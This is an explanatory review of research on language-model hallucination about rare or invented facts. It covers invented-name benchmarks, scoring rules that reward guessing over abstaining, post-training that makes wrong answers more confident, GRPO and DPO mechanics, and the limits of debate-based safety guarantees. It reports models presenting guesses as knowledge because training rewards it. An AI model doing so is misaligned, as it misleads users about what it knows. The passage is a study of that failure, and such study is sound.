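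Six widely used open models answered questions about the full set. Among them, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7.3% of its responses, Qwen 2.5 7B in 9.1%, Mistral 7B in 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%. These models are all fairly small, so size can't explain the tenfold difference.

The wording of the question mattered too. Across the six models, the rate was 16.2% for questions about whether something existed and 33.4% for questions about what it meant, which presume that it exists. The table shows rates for a smaller set of 1,060 terms.

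| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, almost always recognised that a term didn't exist when asked directly, but gave a place of origin for nearly three-quarters of the same terms. As in the Karpathy example, the model has relevant information but doesn't use it to decline. Questions that presume something exists don't always lead to more invention, though. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever invented a date, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as badly when asked whether made-up entities existed (29%) as when asked what they were (29%).

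Larger models did not reliably invent less. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of invention mostly fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Specialist training also gave mixed results. MedGemma 4B invented much less about medical terms than the general model Gemma 3 4B (47% against 90%), but SaulLM 7B, a legal model, invented more about legal terms than the general Mistral 7B (90% against 64%).

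GPT-OSS and a DeepSeek reasoning model had high rates of invention on every type of question except those about existence. Reasoning may not be the cause, because these models differ from the others in many ways, and GPT-OSS invented less at a medium reasoning setting than at a low one. However, Jung and Gonen counted only responses that reached a final answer, and GPT-OSS ran out of space before reaching one more often at the medium setting.

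The rates probably understate how much the models fabricated. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that had counted as abstentions and found false or invented information about related subjects in 11 of them. A model can correctly say that it doesn't recognise a term, then suggest a similar term and describe that one wrongly.

### Can invented names stand in for rare ones?

Jung and Gonen argue that invented names can stand in for rare real ones, which are difficult to test because reliable answers are often hard to find. They compared how often models abstained on invented names, on rare concepts, which appeared no more than 15 times in Dolma, and on common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Eight models answered four types of question about two sets of names, making 64 comparisons. Abstention rates on invented names correlated at 0.755 with those on rare names and at 0.322 with those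 on common names. Models also tended to abstain in similar ways on invented and rare names, for example by saying they were unsure or suggesting a different spelling.

These results support using invented names to rank models by how readily they guess about obscure things. They don't show that a model guesses equally often about invented names and obscure things, because two sets of rates can be highly correlated even if every rate in one is half the corresponding rate in the other. The 64 comparisons also come from only eight models, so they are not independent.

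A rare concept, unlike an invented one, has a correct answer that a model may know. The comparison records whether a model abstained, not whether its answers about rare concepts were right, so the error rate on rare concepts can't be calculated from invented names. At best, invented names can help estimate the conditional hallucination rate, which is how often a model hallucinates when it doesn't know the answer. Calculating the error rate also requires a separate measure of how many rare questions the model can answer.

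Even this estimate could be inaccurate if models recognise rare names but know little about them. If the familiarity account is right, models should refuse questions about such names less often than questions about invented ones. In Brzezinka's test, however, Gemma-4-12B refused 81% of questions about obscure real athletes and 64% about invented ones. With 42 names in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but the test gives no evidence that using invented names overstates how often models refuse.

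The invented entities in *PHANTOMBENCH* also differ from rare real ones in how they are named. Two people who rated samples found them equally plausible but less specific. "Battle for Wagner" is made of familiar words, which may make it easier for a model to say something about than an unfamiliar surname. The invented terms did not differ significantly from rare real terms in plausibility or specificity, so they are probably better substitutes than the invented entities.

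### Errors about facts the model knows

Models sometimes hallucinate about facts that they state correctly when asked differently. Jiang and colleagues collected cases in which Llama 2 7B answered one version of a question correctly and another wrongly. They sorted about 200 of the failures by hand into wrong names, irrelevant text and expressions of uncertainty, then compared subjects at four levels of popularity, based on Wikipedia page views. At each level, 26 to 28 of the roughly 50 failures were wrong names, and the researchers found no significant link between popularity and the type of failure.

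This result shows that, once the model has failed to recall a fact, it is about as likely to give a wrong name for a famous subject as for an obscure one. It doesn't show how often the model fails on either kind of subject. The paper's main text reports a weak tendency to fail more on less popular subjects, but its appendix reports no significant relationship. Nearly a fifth of the failures were expressions of uncertainty, which are usually classed as abstention rather than hallucination. Still, the model gave many wrong names for subjects with more than a million page views, so rarity can't explain every hallucination.

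The direction of a question can also affect whether a model recalls a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared questions that follow the order of the original text with questions that reverse it. If the text said that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, a direct question would ask where Oasis first played, and a reversed one would ask which band first played there. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when asked directly, but 74% when asked in reverse. The reversed questions were no harder when the model could choose from several answers, so it had stored the connection but had trouble recalling it without those choices.

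*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found evidence against another possible explanation, that models confuse the right answer with a more famous one. It tested models on questions that had two scientists as candidate answers. In every setting tested, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. The error rate of one GPT model fell from 13.5% to 8.2%, and that of one DeepSeek model from 41% to 35%. Errors were also less common when at least one of the scientists was very famous, which fits the general pattern that models do better on well-known subjects.

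*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is reworded from errors that persist, and suggests that the persistent ones come from missing or inaccessible knowledge. Errors about invented names belong in the persistent group, while Jiang and colleagues' cases belong in the group that rewording fixes. Errors about rare facts can belong in either, since the strongest models have stored many such facts that they can't readily recall.

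A model's confidence doesn't reliably distinguish the two. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models sometimes give a false answer with high certainty even though they know the correct one. *HACK* (2025) also found such errors, counting cases where the model knew the answer, gave a false one to a naturally worded question, and had a certainty above a set threshold. Methods that make a model abstain when its certainty is low would miss these errors.

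## What does post-training do to answers about rare facts?

A base model that has not learned a fact usually guesses. Post-training can teach it to decline instead, as it did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or reward it for guessing. Post-training can also make the model more likely to give a wrong answer that the base model would have given anyway, or introduce errors the base model didn't make. All of these can change the number of confident false statements, so a higher count doesn't by itself show that post-training created the errors.

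### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, however little a model knows. If a question has a finite number of possible answers and one of them is correct, at least one must have some chance of being correct, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

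Guessing gains little when a model knows nothing relevant. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, or about 0.003. If the model knows the month, a guess earns about ten times as much. Binary grading therefore favours guessing about both famous and obscure subjects, but it should produce more false statements about obscure ones, because models are more often unsure about them.

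Penalising wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

Answering beats abstaining only when this is above zero, that is, when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold *t*, the penalty must be

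$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points and the expected score is 4*p* − 3.

| Probability that the answer is right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A grader could instead give 0.75 points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This only rescales the scores, so the best decision on each question stays the same. Human exams have long used such schemes. OpenAI cites India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

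Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential AI benchmarks in 2025, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, admitting ignorance might score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

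Most of the ten benchmarks test reasoning, mathematics, programming or following instructions, not recall of obscure facts. The argument therefore assumes that a habit of guessing that raises scores on those tests carries over to questions about little-known people. It also depends on how strongly benchmark scores influence developers' choice of models and training methods, which Kalai and colleagues did not measure. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declines far more questions than o4-mini and scores slightly lower on SimpleQA, so benchmark scores don't fully determine which models developers release. Models already guess before post-training, so binary grading better explains why guessing persists after post-training than where it came from.

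### Telling models what a wrong answer costs

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", questions that state how the grader will score correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A model could then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and decline when the penalty is large. They ran the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA twice, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit.

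| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 99% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98% |

One instruction raised GPT-5-mini's conditional hallucination rate from 25% to 98%. The share of questions it answered rose by 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 points, though that was enough to overtake o4-mini. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. GPT-5-mini had therefore mostly declined questions it couldn't answer, and the instruction changed its willingness to guess much more than its access to facts.

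A second experiment tested whether scoring rules affect the case for adopting a method that reduces hallucination. Each model answered every question twice and then checked whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The table shows scores without and with this check. In the last two columns, a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not mentioned | Score with penalty, scoring not mentioned | Score with penalty, scoring stated |
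|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, but it raised every model's score when errors were penalized, even if the question didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty in the question raised scores further.

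Kalai and colleagues also report that the check slightly improved accuracy when they told models to guess. In that test, however, the procedure chose the better of two answers and never abstained, so the improvement doesn't show that abstaining can raise a model's score under binary grading.

Stating a penalty did not make the models cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. Users also rarely say how sure they want a model to be. SimpleQA doesn't sort its questions by popularity, so neither experiment shows whether models respond to a penalty differently when the facts are rare.

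### Training a model to guess or decline

Those experiments changed the instructions given to finished models. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, changed the training itself. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B on questions from TriviaQA, with two reward schemes that differed only in the score for "I don't know":

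| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Result on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scheme | +2 | −3 | −3 | The model increasingly guessed |
| Second scheme | +2 | −3 | 0 | The model increasingly declined |

Under the first scheme, guessing never scores worse than declining to answer. Under the second, an answer improves the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. The model is small and old by current standards, but the experiment is more direct evidence than a survey of benchmarks, because changing the reward changed the model's tendency to guess.

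Kang and colleagues explain the result with a general hypothesis about fine-tuning. When a model can't connect a training question to anything it has learned, it can still reduce its training error by finding one response, or mixture of responses, that works best across all such questions. In symbols, this blind guess is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

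Here $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for training example *i*, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the response distribution *P* does on that example. The formula leaves out the question because, by assumption, the model can't use it. The model then defaults to this guess on other unfamiliar questions.

To test the hypothesis for supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained three versions of the model on TriviaQA. They measured a question's familiarity by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. The first version was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave false answers to unfamiliar test questions. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it declined more often as test questions became less familiar. The third was trained to say "I don't know" equally often, but to randomly chosen questions, and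 it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often.

Training on a true answer can therefore teach a model to make up answers if the base model hasn't learned the fact, because the model learns to give a specific name or date regardless. The third version also shows that examples of abstention work only when they appear on questions the model can't answer.

The same problem affects reward models, which developers often train separately to predict how good a response is when they have no answer key. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. The models tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, even false ones, if all the unfamiliar examples in training were correct, and as false if those examples were all false. A reward model may therefore approve an invented detail about an obscure person because it has no more information about that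 person than the model it is grading.

### More confidence in wrong answers

Post-training also changes the probability a model gives to its answers. OpenAI notes, for example, that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues studied the change on 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with the versions their developers had tuned to follow instructions.

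Huang and colleagues measured a model's confidence in an answer of *T* tokens by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to them:

$$\bar{p} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

An answer made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.93 has a confidence of 0.96. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 98.6% were false statements, not faults in the automatic grading. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

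| Model | Confident errors, base → tuned | Increase | All wrong answers, base → tuned | Share of confident answers that were correct, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14 times | 10,622 → 12,971 | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35 times | 12,036 → 13,761 | 97% → 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 16 times | 9,947 → 12,090 | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10 times | 9,423 → 11,652 | 97% → 89% |
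| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 20 times | 10,668 → 12,512 | 96% → 77% |

When a base model gave an answer at least 95% probability, the answer was almost always right. After tuning, as many as a quarter of such answers were wrong. The tuned models also gave roughly two to four times as many correct answers with high confidence, but the number of confident errors grew by a much larger factor.

The number of wrong answers rose by only 14–24%, which suggests that tuning mostly made existing errors more confident. But the counts don't show how the answer to each question changed, so some confident errors may be on questions that the base model answered correctly.

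It is also unclear whether tuning made these models less accurate overall. In the main results, accuracy falls by 8 to 11 percentage points in every model. In the appendix, a breakdown by question set shows accuracy rising by 9 to 15 points, and the counts of confident errors differ too. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether tuning created additional errors, but both sets show 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after tuning.

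### Confident errors in the tail

On PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly Wikipedia page views, a range that includes both obscure and moderately well-known subjects. This fits the idea that models are most likely to fabricate details about names they recognise but have learned little about. The support is weak because Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the models recognised the names.

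PopQA has more obscure subjects than TriviaQA. In the appendix's breakdown, confident errors were about twice as common on PopQA, making up 4% to 9% of the tuned models' answers compared with 2% to 5% on TriviaQA. Much of this gap comes from the larger number of wrong answers on PopQA, but those wrong answers were also 1.3 to 1.6 times as likely to be confident as the ones on TriviaQA. Rare facts therefore seem to lead to more confident errors both because models get more of them wrong and because tuned models' wrong answers about them are somewhat more likely to be confident.

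Huang and colleagues also measured how close the models came to the right answer. For 500 confident errors from each of two models, they ranked every token by its probability at the start of the answer and recorded the correct token's rank.

| Model | Question set | Median position of the correct token | Correct token outside the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 42nd | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 6th | 8% |
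| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 16th | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 5th | 6% |

On TriviaQA, the models had often come close to the right answer. On PopQA, the low positions suggest that they had never learned many of the facts, or could not recall them at all. In those cases, post-training probably made the models present guesses as knowledge, rather than replacing correct answers with false ones.

The models also tended to repeat their confident errors. Across ten new answers sampled at a moderate level of randomness, Mistral-7B repeated its false answer 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B 72%. A check that compares two answers, like the one Kalai and colleagues used, would miss many of these errors. Disagreement between sampled answers was a fairly good sign of error in base models, where it ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a correct one 78% of the time. In tuned models it did so only 51% of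 the time, barely better than chance.

### How much comes from the chat format?

Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat format, which could itself make them more confident. Huang and colleagues also gave tuned models questions in a plain format, to separate the effect of the chat format from the effect of changes to the models' weights.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain format |
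|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

In the plain format, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights cause most of the increase. Their counts don't support this, because only 51% of the increase remained in that format for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B. The comparison is also inexact because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two example answers, which the plain prompt lacked.

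### Which training stages raise confidence?

Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, has a published checkpoint from after each stage of post-training. Huang and colleagues tested all of them on the same questions. Entropy, in the last column, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident correct answers, as a share of all questions | Entropy at the first token |
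|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 6.5% | 3.63 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 13.3% | 2.82 |
| After preference optimisation | 621 | 21.3% | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 24.6% | 1.94 |

An entropy of 3.63 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 38 tokens, and 1.94 to choosing evenly among about 7. Confidence rose at every stage, and the number of confident errors increased most during preference optimisation. The final stage, which used binary rewards, raised that number by another 37%. This is consistent with the argument that binary scoring encourages guessing, but the experiment included no model trained with a different reward, and it measured confidence, not willingness to abstain.

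The pattern was less regular in a sequence of checkpoints built on Mistral-7B. The number of confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after preference optimisation. The drop was largely due to longer answers. The fine-tuned model wrote full sentences, in which several words could often have come next, and this lowered the average probability of an answer even when the model gave the name a high probability. With a confidence threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model.

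Huang and colleagues trace part of the rise to the mathematics of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for the preference stage. Let Δ be the extent to which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For each pair, DPO minimises

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

where σ is an S-shaped function and β is a positive constant. The expression keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always pushes the two responses further apart, though with less and less force. If the responses differ on a fact the model has never learned, Huang and colleagues argue, training can satisfy this objective by making the model surer of its output without giving it any basis for the answer.

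They tested this by running DPO for ten passes on a version of Mistral-7B that its developer had already tuned. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they capped how strongly DPO could push the model, with a lower cap where the model was less certain, confident errors totaled 1,559 after the eighth pass and accuracy stayed at 47.6%. Prolonged preference training can therefore create errors as well as raise confidence in existing ones. After a single pass, though, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2%, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what causes the rise in ordinary post-training.

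Confidence rose by similar factors in the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, but Huang and colleagues tested nothing larger. GPT-5-mini often abstains, which shows that post-training can produce a model that declines most of the questions it can't answer. The rise in confidence may therefore depend more on how developers post-train a model than on post-training itself.

### New errors from learning unfamiliar facts

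Fine-tuning a model on rare facts to reduce errors about them can damage what it already knows, as it did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones during fine-tuning. As a model eventually learns the unfamiliar facts, its errors on facts it already knew increase roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned.

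*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reproduced the effect and added a control. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of known and unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. In the first pass or two through the training data, the model learned how to respond to questions and answered up to 93% of the test questions correctly. Its accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. In the control, where the researchers trained the model only on known facts, accuracy stayed steady.

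The control shows that learning the new facts, not fine-tuning in general, caused the decline, which the study describes as forgetting. This differs from the copied habit of answering that Kang and colleagues observed, because here the model gives wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. Both can happen in the same training run.

New facts may cause more hallucination when they are concentrated in one type of knowledge. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on artificial biographies containing several types of knowledge. Hallucination increased when all the examples of one type were new to the model, and the share of new facts within a type mattered more than their share of the whole dataset. If so, a set of examples only about obscure scientists' birthdays could increase hallucination even if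 it were a small part of the training data.

Dang and colleagues also found that learning new facts weakened the models' attention to the important names in a question, so their answers depended more on the surrounding words. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored much of this attention and substantially reduced hallucination.

### False claims that models learn from themselves

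Reinforcement learning can add errors even when every training question has a correct answer key. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, not the reasoning before it. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model whose reasoning places Mount Everest in Arizona. The model retracts the claim and reaches the correct final answer, so training makes the entire response more probable, including the false claim.

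Atmakuru and Goyal studied six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, using two sets of 3,609 training questions. One set came from TriviaQA. The other was about stories and articles from a reading-comprehension dataset. The models first learned these texts through further pretraining. False claims appeared in 27% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning.

The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to extract false claims from responses with correct final answers, then turned each claim into a multiple-choice question. For the Everest example, they would ask where the mountain is, with Arizona and three other wrong places as the options. They put this question to checkpoints saved before and after the model trained on the response. The memorisation score of a false claim *h* is

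$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j,h) - a(M_p,h)$$

Here $M_p$ is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the response, and $M_T$ is the final checkpoint. The value of *a* is 1 if a checkpoint chooses the false claim and 0 otherwise. If the model didn't choose Arizona before the training step but chose it at three of the four later checkpoints, the score would be 0.75. An average score of 5 points means that later checkpoints chose five more false claims per hundred than the checkpoint just before training.

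Claims in rewarded responses scored an average of 4.83 points. For comparison, Atmakuru and Goyal extracted false claims from the models' responses to questions not used in training. Those claims averaged 0.17, so a general increase in confidence during training can't explain the difference. The effect appeared in all six models and was somewhat larger for the stories (5.66 points) than for TriviaQA (4.01).

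Retracting a claim made almost no difference. The scores for retracted and unretracted claims differed by less than 0.2 points in every model. Neither a second pass of training nor a penalty for moving too far from the starting model erased the claims that models had memorised in the first pass. The penalty reduced the average score on the story questions by only about half a point.

Models memorised false claims most strongly on questions they usually got wrong. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. If only one of eight rollouts is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, whereas if seven are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 0.4. GRPO therefore reinforces a false claim in the only correct answer to a hard question much more strongly than a false claim in one of many correct answers to an easy question.

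Training also made models less likely to reject the false claims. In another version of the test, the researchers replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", which was then the right choice. After training on the claims, models chose it less often, by an average of 7.23 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the rate fell from 32.5% to 27.1%. The researchers count this choice as abstention, although rejecting the listed options is easier than volunteering "I don't know".

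The multiple-choice format also limits the main result. A model that picks Arizona from four wrong locations for Mount Everest may never say unprompted that the mountain is there. Atmakuru and Goyal also measured the probability of the false claims given the original questions. The probability of the rewarded claims rose sharply after training on them and stayed higher, but the held-out claims showed no comparable rise. This makes it more likely that the rewarded claims could reappear in ordinary answers, but the study doesn't measure how often they do.

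The study compared questions the models trained on with questions they didn't, so it can't fully separate the effect of rewarding a particular claim from other effects of training on its question. Hard questions also aren't necessarily about rare facts, and the study didn't sort them by popularity. It left out questions that no rollout answered correctly, which would include many about the most obscure facts. On those questions every advantage is zero, so training neither reinforces the false claims in the reasoning nor corrects the false answers.

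## How often do training rewards reach rare facts?

Post-training can also barely change a model's answers about rare facts, because few of its prompts ask about them. Coverage is the share of training prompts that reward the model on questions about rare facts, and the share of distinct rare facts that those prompts include. If coverage is low enough, a model can earn nearly the maximum reward while inventing every answer about obscure people and places.

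### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose a share τ of training prompts ask about rare facts, the model knows none of the answers, and inventing an answer earns Δ less reward than abstaining. A model that invents an answer to every such prompt then loses an average of τΔ per training prompt. If τ is 0.001 and Δ is 1, the loss is 0.001. Training that stops once the average reward is within 0.002 of the best possible can therefore stop while the model still invents all of these answers.

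More generally, if training stops within ε of the best possible average, the share *h* of tail questions on which the model may still invent an answer is

$$h \le \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau\Delta}\right)$$

The tail may come up much more often in users' questions than in training prompts. In the table, 5% of users' questions are about the tail, ε is 0.002, and Δ is 1. All of these numbers are invented.

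| Share of training prompts about the tail | Tail answers the model may invent | Invented tail answers, as a share of all answers to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 5% |
| 1% | 20% | 1% |
| 5% | 4% | 0.2% |

Under a binary reward, Δ is zero however many tail questions the training set contains. Low coverage matters when abstaining earns more than inventing an answer, especially if the difference is small. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. With Δ at 0.1, the same stopping rule would allow the model to invent every answer to tail questions even if they made up 2% of prompts.

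The argument explains how training can leave a model's habit of inventing answers about rare facts in place, rather than how training would create that habit. A model that already declined to answer questions about rare facts would earn no more reward by inventing answers. But base models usually guess, so training has to change their behaviour, and there is little pressure to do so when the average reward is already close to its maximum.

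### Guarantees about average error

The same gap appears in proposals for training AI systems whose work people can't easily check. In one proposal, debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a human judge's decision determines both systems' rewards. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined how a developer might argue that a research assistant trained by debate is safe to use inside an AI company. One step in the argument is that a system that plays the debate game almost perfectly makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.

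"Almost perfectly" means that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain more than a small amount α in expected payoff by changing strategy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define the payoff over questions drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and consider a debate procedure successful if it leads to correct answers on "almost all" of them. Each debate has a payoff between −1 and 1, so changing behaviour on a share τ of questions can alter the expected payoff by at most 2τ. If the tail makes up a share τ = 0.001 of questions and α is 0.002, an approximate equilibrium is compatible with any behaviour on the tail.

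Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where a few mistakes can do little harm. They also propose to continue training while the system is in use, with a debate about every answer and regular updates to the model. Training prompts would then match users' questions. In the example above, this would raise the tail's share from 0.1% to 5% and cut the permitted share of invented answers in the tail to 4%. But a subject that made up only 0.1% of users' questions would remain unprotected, and rare facts usually belong to such subjects.

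Continued training also helps only if the judge can recognise the truth. Buhl and colleagues note that step-by-step argument may be unable to establish some true statements, and give research taste as a possible example. A private person's birthday is probably another, since it can't be worked out by reasoning.

### When a sampled question teaches nothing

A training set with many questions about rare facts may still teach the model little about them, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group is wrong. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on questions at the edge of the model's ability. Questions about facts the model has never learned are too hard for it, so they contribute little to training.

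*DRIFT* (2026), a method for handling easy and hard training questions differently, uses the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers. If each of *n* rollouts is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, that probability is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The table applies the formula to a binary reward.

| Chance that one rollout is correct | Groups of 8 with a learning signal | Groups of 32 with a learning signal |
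|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365, a random birthday | 2% | 8% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | over 99% |

With eight rollouts per prompt and a 1% chance that each guess is correct, about 92% of groups are entirely wrong and contribute no learning signal. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are about rare facts, only about 8 of those 100 would produce any signal in one pass. More rollouts help, but they take more computing power.

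Developers often discard groups whose rewards are all identical, because they provide no training signal. *Olmo 3* removed every such group and drew new prompts until the batch was full. This is an efficient way to improve performance in mathematics, where a slightly easier problem teaches a related skill. But when the facts are unrelated, the model trains on questions it can sometimes answer and skips those it always gets wrong.

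Some indirect evidence suggests that these empty groups matter. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which every rollout failed and found a correlation of −0.86 between that share and a model's relative performance across training checkpoints. Weaker models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that the missing signal caused the lower performance.

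In safety training, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a model learned nothing from GRPO with 30 prompts but did learn with 1,000. The paper suggests that a small set may contain too few prompts whose rollouts differ in safety, since a group of equally unsafe responses produces no reward signal. It doesn't report how many groups had identical rewards, so this explanation remains untested.

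### Rewards for lucky guesses

When a group with a 1% success rate does contain a correct answer, it nearly always contains just one. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, examined how strongly GRPO reinforces such an answer. Under a binary reward, a correct rollout's advantage is

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of wrong rollouts}}{\text{number of correct rollouts}}}$$

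The formula gives a single correct answer among eight about 2.6 times as much weight as each correct answer in a group where half are correct. It gives a correct answer the same weight whether the model recalled it or guessed it.

A lucky guess at a birthday is still correct, so the model may learn something about that person. If all eight rollouts were guesses and only one was right, the advantages add up to zero, and training mainly moves probability from the seven wrong dates to the right one without directly making the model more willing to guess. But if one of the eight was "I don't know", a binary reward makes that response less likely along with the wrong dates.

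Wang, Basu and colleagues note that the effect is small when guesses almost never succeed and large when there are few possible answers. Asking which country an obscure village is in is closer to multiple choice than asking who its mayor is. If a guess at the country succeeds 20% of the time, 83% of groups of eight answers produce a learning signal, even if the model knows nothing about the village. Questions about rare facts with guessable answers may therefore give the strongest training signal while teaching the model to rely on how a name sounds.

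The researchers tested a replacement that gives every correct answer the same weight. It raised the accuracy of a model with half a billion parameters by 1 to 6 percentage points over GRPO on all four mathematics tests with a small set of possible answers. Results on four open-answer tests were mixed. This suggests that the weighting affects what models learn, but none of the eight tests concerned obscure facts. Olmo's developers removed the division by the standard deviation from their version of GRPO. When only one of eight answers is correct, this change reduces that answer's advantage from 2.6 to 0.875.

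### Abstention has to be sampled first

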